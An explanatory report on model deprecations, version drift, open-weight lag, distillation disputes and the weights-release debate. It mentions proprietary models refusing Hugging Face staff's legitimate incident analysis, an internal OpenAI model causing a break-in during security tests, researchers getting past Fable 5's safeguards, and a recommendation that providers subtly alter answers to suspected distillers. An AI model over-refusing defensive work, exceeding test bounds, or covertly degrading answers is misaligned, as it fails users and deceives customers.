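OpenAI had offered Codex as a free beta, so customers had less reason to expect it to last. Even so, Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision to discontinue it a "major strategic misstep", because three days' notice made developers doubt that they could build on OpenAI's products. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that after complaints, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available to researchers. They had to apply through a form for access, which OpenAI offered only "for a limited period of time".

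OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 models as replacements for Codex, but they could not replace it in every experiment. Outsiders had been able to compare code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002, its instruction-tuned version, to see what the tuning alone changed, as HELM did with school mathematics. Without public access to code-davinci-002, only OpenAI and the researchers it approved could make that comparison.

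### The retirement of GPT-3

OpenAI gave more warning when it retired GPT-3. In July 2023, it announced that ada, babbage, curie, davinci and their instruction-tuned versions, including text-davinci-003, would stop working on 4 January 2024. From that day, programs that called one of the four base models would run on a replacement, babbage-002 or davinci-002, even if nobody had changed their code.

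Customers who had fine-tuned a GPT-3 model had to train a replacement. Others had used OpenAI's older models to turn documents into lists of numbers for searching. They had to convert every document again because numbers from different models are not comparable. OpenAI admitted that switching would be difficult and offered to pay for the new conversions.

OpenAI has since retired the replacements too. Its *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and babbage-002, and its *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October for the last version of gpt-3.5-turbo and the models customers had fine-tuned from it. Nobody can now repeat HELM's tests of davinci or text-davinci-002 through the public API.

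OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. GPT-5 customers got six months' notice of its shutdown on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 customers got only three months.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Developers typically announced a model's retirement eleven months after release and stopped serving it at sixteen months. By the announcement, the typical leading model's share of revenue had fallen to a fortieth of its peak, so most customers had already left.

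The customers who stayed may have had good reasons. A leading model's share of traffic halved in about nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and did not decline in translation. Businesses that have tested a model for a particular task also switch more slowly, and few of them buy through OpenRouter. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model's weights do not wear out, so a retired model would still perform its old task as well as before.

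### Changes between versions

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Customers who asked for gpt-3.5-turbo got the version OpenAI recommended at the time. They could ask for a dated version instead, but OpenAI promised only that it would support the first of these, dated 1 March 2023, until at least 1 June.

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

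Many people took the second result as evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Critics objected that the test partly measured formatting. The June version tended to enclose its code in marks that make it display neatly in a chat window but are not valid Python, so the test counted correct programs as failures. With the marks removed, the June version did better than the March version. The researchers' own summary refers to "formatting mistakes".

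The objection removes the evidence that GPT-4 lost ability, but customers would still have had a problem. The new marks would have broken any company's software that ran GPT-4's answers automatically, just as bad code would have.

Comparing two dated versions cannot reveal changes that happen in between. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. It did not investigate why the answers changed, and outsiders could not find out because they could not inspect the model.

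Holding the weights prevents this kind of drift. Someone who runs GPT-J with the same software and always picks the most likely token should get almost exactly the same output each time. A hosted open-weight model can still drift because the host may replace it, as Churilov's trouble with DeepSeek's API suggests.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Governments can also cut off access to a model that runs on a company's servers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality. Froman complains in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that US citizens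 lost access too, although the order allowed them to use the models. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic says several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right, the order had little effect on what attackers could do. Kimi's weights were available for download, and Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

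Customers can't easily predict whether this will happen again. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the government's current approach as a licensing system in practice. The administration hadn't published its framework by October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

The episode also shows an advantage of the API, because every customer got Anthropic's fix at once without installing anything. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passed those to an older model. Developers of open-weight models can publish a corrected version but cannot repair the copies people already have, an objection Björkegren records in a survey of the debate.

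A centrally controlled service can still be unreliable. When OpenAI launched gpt-3.5-turbo, it admitted that its uptime had fallen short of its own expectations for two months.

### What people did with the weights

In 2022, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University released FauxPilot, a free program that provided code completion like GitHub Copilot's but ran CodeGen on the user's own hardware. FauxPilot made CodeGen more convenient to use but did not improve its accuracy. The user's editor sent unfinished code to a local server, which returned suggestions, so a company could use it without sending its source code to GitHub or OpenAI. The largest CodeGen model needs about 32 gigabytes for its weights, and the 6.1-billion-parameter model needs about 12.

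Research into how models store facts needed the weights even more. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 and GPT-J with a method called causal tracing:

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded the numbers that each layer of the network produced on the way to the answer, "Seattle".
2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so the model no longer gave the right answer.
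3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original numbers at a single point in the network, to see which points brought "Seattle" back.

Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. The researchers concluded that these layers help recall facts about the subject. They then changed some of these layers' weights so that the model gave a different answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the question. In later work, they changed thousands of facts in GPT-J at once.

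Successful editing does not prove that the facts were stored in those layers. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) edited different layers of GPT-J and found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer would work best. They could test the earlier conclusion because they had the weights of the same model. Neither the original experiment nor this test would have been possible through an API that returns only text and probabilities.

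### Prices in 2026

API prices have fallen sharply since GPT-3. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 costs roughly a sixtieth of what the cheapest such model did 45 months earlier. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls by about 70% a year. Most of the fall comes from new models rather than price cuts on old ones, so customers who stay with one version miss most of the savings.

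*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compared the prices of leading models around Kimi K3's release in July 2026. The first two columns of figures are in dollars per million tokens, and the third is the cost of running every test in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
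|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Proprietary | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar scores on the index. Kimi cost 40% less than Opus per token but only 35% less for the whole set of tests. Compared with Fable 5, which scored higher, Kimi cost 70% less per token but only 57% less for the tests, partly because it wrote about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Kimi was also the slowest model in the table.

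Earlier studies cited by Björkegren found that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less than equally capable proprietary ones. But open weights do not guarantee a low price. The discount for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was much smaller, and the proprietary Grok 4.5 was cheaper to test than either open-weight model.

Few users could run Kimi K3 themselves. At two bytes for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights would take up 5,600 gigabytes, enough to fill 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even at half a byte per parameter, they would need 18 of these GPUs. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the release because it couldn't meet demand. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model for a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best for a single GPU 23 points below.

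In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open-weight models reached production 12 percentage points less often than proprietary ones. Asked about the difficulties of using open models, 27% of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs and 24% named maintenance, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

Most people who use the largest open-weight models pay for an API, as GPT-3's customers did, but they are less dependent on the developer. When DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August 2026, its customers could look for another company hosting the same model, an option GPT-3's customers never had.

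## How capabilities spread and how long open models lag

Customers can change hosts if they use an open-weight model, but the model has to be good enough for their work. Since 2020, open-weight models have taken between two months and two years to match particular proprietary ones.

### How a capability leaves its first developer

A developer that publishes its method tells others what works and roughly what it costs. OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and InstructGPT described the models' design, the amount of training and, for InstructGPT, the training formulas. Other developers still had to find data and computing power and train their own models, as EleutherAI did with GPT-J, Salesforce with CodeGen and Meta with OPT.

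Secrecy slows the spread of capabilities but doesn't seem to stop it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then competitors work out what it did and close the gap.

Fine-tuning released weights is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. Databricks spent less than $30 fine-tuning GPT-J to answer requests, but this added little to the model's knowledge.

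Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it requires access only to those outputs. Alpaca, Dolly 1.0 and GPT4All-J were all trained this way on outputs from OpenAI's models. The Berkeley imitation study found that distillation transferred style much better than knowledge.

Someone could also steal the weights, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

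Closing one route helps less if others stay open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models each route as having a constant rate of success per year. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …

The average wait is 1/λ years. Suppose independent training would take an average of two years (a rate of 0.5) and distillation one year (a rate of 1). With both routes available, the rates add to 1.5, so the average wait is 1/1.5 years, or eight months. Blocking distillation would raise it to two years, while blocking independent training would raise it only to one.

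### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also allege that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and used resellers to hide their identity. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they call it the core of these companies' strategy.

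American developers had made similar accusations earlier. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can see its own logs, but it also competes with these companies.

Some details in the advisory do not fit the public record:

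- The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The research group Epoch AI dates the release of these models to August and September 2025.
- They list GPT-3 among the models Moonshot used in a campaign dating from at least mid-2025. OpenAI had retired GPT-3 in January 2024.
- They also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.
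- They say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. This may have been enough time for some late fine-tuning, but not for pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

These problems make the advisory weak evidence for its claim that distillation was the core of the companies' work, though they do not show that the companies are innocent.

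The Chinese government rejected the accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporter. China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the September advisory by calling distillation a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July, after earlier accusations about Kimi K3, the ministry had said that the US had no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models, but did not name any of them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

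The ministry argues that Chinese companies did not depend on distillation and that everyone uses it. Both claims could be true, but neither is a response to the charge about fraudulent accounts.

American companies disagreed among themselves too. Caixin Global reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without permission. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation.

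Distillation probably shortens the lag for companies that already have strong base models. In the Berkeley study, narrow training data improved the skill it covered, and the agencies say the Chinese companies targeted particular skills such as reasoning and software engineering. A company that only copied would always be behind, because the model it copies has to exist first. But all six companies also train their own models, so whether they can get ahead does not depend on distillation alone.

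### How to measure lag

The lag is the time between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it:

lag at release = *R* − *T*(*S*)

*R* is the date the open-weight model's weights became public, and *S* is the model's score. *T*(*S*) is the first date on which any publicly available proprietary model had scored at least *S*.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

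No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the open-weight lag had grown daily to 93 days. This lag is the time since a proprietary model reached Kimi's level. The best proprietary model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the lag does not predict how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

The lag of open models at release has risen and fallen. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

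The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its API eleven days before it published the weights, so counting from the API launch would reduce its lag from 95 days to 84.

### The lag in GPT-J's time

The same subtraction gives rough lags for the earlier models:

| Proprietary model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B, June 2020 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 12 months |
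| GPT-3 175B, June 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-3 175B, June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months |
| Codex 12B, July 2021 | CodeGen 16B, March 2022 | 8 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, August 2023 | 9 months |

Volunteers took 12 months to reproduce one of OpenAI's smaller models with GPT-J. This figure doesn't measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the best proprietary model, because OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 175B.

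The lag for the full-size GPT-3 depends on what counts as open. Meta gave OPT's largest version only to researchers who applied for it. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, was the first model of about this size that anyone could download. These two rows match models by size, not score. OPT was the strongest open-weight model in HELM, so BLOOM's release did not necessarily give everyone GPT-3's level of performance.

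The comparison with ChatGPT covers only short Python functions, and the two open-weight models solved just a few more problems than ChatGPT on the stricter EvalPlus tests. GPT-4 was already five months old by then and well ahead of both open-weight models.

These lags are longer than the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues also see lags shrinking over time. They divide the history of language models since 2022 into three eras and find that, in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first proprietary model. But three eras are few data points, and the researchers chose where each era begins after seeing what happened.

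### Why current estimates differ

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
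| Raschka, November 2026 | General ability, on the day of release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, 29 days later | 93 days |

The average lag over time is usually higher than the lag at release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no better open-weight model had appeared in between, the lag would have grown from 95 days to 195 and then dropped to 64. The average over that period would have been 145 days, or nearly five months. Epoch AI's figure of four months and Raschka's figure of 64 days can therefore both be right.

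Lag also varies with the skill tested. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, as proprietary models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step exercise that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such exercises.

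The gap on cyber tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI warned that open-weight models might not soon match two proprietary models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months. This is slightly longer than AISI's estimate for short tasks, but the lag may not have grown, because Epoch used different tests.

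Epoch's general index combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch measured an average lag of about three months for open models, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the later figure of four months a slight widening. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* compares Epoch's index with a general index from Artificial Analysis and finds that they produce noticeably different histories. One reason could be that the Artificial Analysis index uses tests designed for today's models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that models from 2023 all score low on it, so their order is unreliable.

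Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models prepare more for public tests. The private tests may also cover skills at which these models are weaker, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

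All these estimates compare open models only with released proprietary models, so they show what customers give up by choosing open weights but understate the companies' own lead. OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, most of a year before it launched ChatGPT. Counting from then, the lag on Python problems is about a year and a half instead of nine months. OpenAI still has models that nobody outside the company can use. In August 2026, it disclosed that an internal research model, IM1, had been the main cause of a break-in at Hugging Face during its security tests.

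Whether the gap seems to be closing depends on the unit as well. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leading developer with one that has a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective computing power of both, but the leader also spends more each year. After *t* years their computing power is *bᵗC₀* and *aᵗC₀*, with *b* greater than *a*. On a test that stops at 100%, both eventually approach the ceiling and the gap in points disappears. If ability instead grows with the logarithm of computing power, the gap is:

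log(*bᵗC₀*) − log(*aᵗC₀*) = *t*(log *b* − log *a*)

This gap grows every year. Two models can get closer on one measure while moving further apart on another. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time has an accuracy only 0.9 percentage points lower than one that is right 99.9% of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes.

Measuring lag in months avoids part of this problem, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which model reached a given score first. It doesn't help when models have nearly solved a test, because chance then determines which one scores higher, as it did with the best models on HumanEval.

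### What people did with GPT-J

The best-documented misuse of GPT-J is GPT-4chan. According to The Gradient, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J to imitate users of 4chan, a message board, then ran bots there that posed as people. *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, says the training data contained more than 134 million posts from the site's "politically incorrect" board. Another research group had already published those posts, so Kilcher could build the bots from a public model and a public dataset.

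The bots posted about 15,000 times in a day. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that users took several days to realise they were dealing with a bot, and that two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, led a public condemnation. Kilcher defended the model in Fortune's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan by Yannic Kilcher draw ethics questions* (2022), saying it gave more truthful answers than similar models. That claim relied on TruthfulQA, which can count an uninformative answer as true, and a better score would not have justified deceiving people.

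This almost certainly happened, because Kilcher published a video about it and released the model. The harm is much less certain. Kilcher estimated that the bots wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts that day, but the board was already full of abusive posts, and nobody measured how the extra ones affected readers.

The evidence about WormGPT is weaker. In July 2023, the security company SlashNext reported that someone was selling the chatbot on a cybercrime forum. SlashNext used it to write a persuasive email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice. The seller said WormGPT was built on GPT-J but kept the training data secret. The claim is plausible because GPT-J was free, easy to fine-tune and not trained to refuse requests, but outsiders could not inspect WormGPT's weights to check it. SlashNext's test also did not measure how many people criminals had defrauded with the chatbot.

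Beneficial uses are easier to document than harmful ones because researchers and companies publish their work and criminals usually don't. The documented benefits include the research on how models learn and store facts, NovelAI's writing service and the instruction-tuned models from Databricks and Nomic AI. Having more documented benefits does not prove that the benefits were greater than the harms.

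Newer open-weight models have more serious uses in both defence and attack. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked proprietary models to analyse the attack. Commey recounts that these models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 events, without sending sensitive material to another company. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

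### The argument over releasing weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. GPT-4chan is a small example. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, first switched off its online demo and then blocked downloads. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever* reports that Hugging Face looked for a way to limit access to researchers but found none. By then, according to *AI trained on 4chan*, people had downloaded the model and put copies elsewhere. The block may still have helped, since Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the main sites a significant barrier to casual misuse.

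Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. GPT-J doesn't test this argument because it had no safeguards to remove. AISI's experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro is more relevant. When the model refused some cyber tasks, the institute asked again a few times. The developer of a proprietary model could have noticed the repeated requests and closed the account, but nobody can do this when a model runs on a private machine.

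Irreversibility makes a mistake more costly, but it doesn't show that a particular release is a mistake. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that the risk of an open-weight model should be measured against what people could use instead. The extra harm a release causes is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

This test assumes that someone can estimate what would have happened without the release. When GPT-J came out, a troll could already have fine-tuned GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, which were free but wrote less convincingly. GPT-3 wrote better, but OpenAI could have cut off a customer who used it to flood a message board. GPT-J therefore probably added some risk, and the documented harm suggests that the added risk was small. Nobody trained GPT-2 on the same posts for comparison.

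Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one seems acceptable. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total risk would rise by 63%.

Commey asks a narrower question, which is whom withholding a model delays. If a group finds an adequate substitute at rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Releasing a model with usefulness *q* therefore adds this much to the group's expected capability at that time:

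added capability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's example, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, because attackers can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds 0.39*q* for the attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders. But casual attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly the full *q*.

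In Commey's model, whether release is the best policy depends on how much harm casual attackers do, how many defenders use the released AI model and how severe irreversible losses are. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32% of cases.

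The history of GPT-3 partly fits this model. Microsoft had a licence within months, and other large companies trained similar models themselves. Academics and hobbyists without API access waited a year for GPT-J and about two years for a model of GPT-3's size, so withholding the weights delayed the people with the fewest alternatives. But few of them were defending anyone against attacks, and GPT-J was probably too weak to help attackers or defenders much. The case therefore does not show which side would benefit more from the release of a dangerous model.

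For such a model, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before a public release after τ years:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, and λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute. The formula can be applied to the lag by treating the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model as the public release. With a five-month lag and Commey's example rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), defenders have a 55% chance of being protected before attackers get the capability. If defenders needed two years on average (μ = 0.5), the chance would be 16%. Nobody has measured these rates, but the calculation shows that a lag of a few months protects only organisations that can act quickly.

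*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when tests give credible evidence that the risks are manageable. GPT-J would probably have met that standard. The rule is harder to apply to stronger models, because testers have to anticipate before release what people will do after removing the safeguards and training the model further.

### The US debate in 2026

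The US government supported open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A year later, the release of Kimi K3 started a debate about whether to restrict such models. US officials threatened to investigate Chinese developers and impose sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce noted that nearly 200 American startups had urged the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese models. By September, according to Krikorian's introduction to Mozilla's report, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

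Commey points out that US controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it already has. A US ban on using those weights would have bound law-abiding companies such as Hugging Face, which needed GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, but attackers abroad would have kept their copies. The ban might still have discouraged some casual misuse at home and kept American businesses from depending on Chinese developers.

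The September advisory instead covers access to proprietary models. In it, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Altered answers would make copying less worthwhile, but they could also mislead a legitimate customer whose heavy use looks like distillation. That customer might not notice, and could not check the model because the developer holds the weights.
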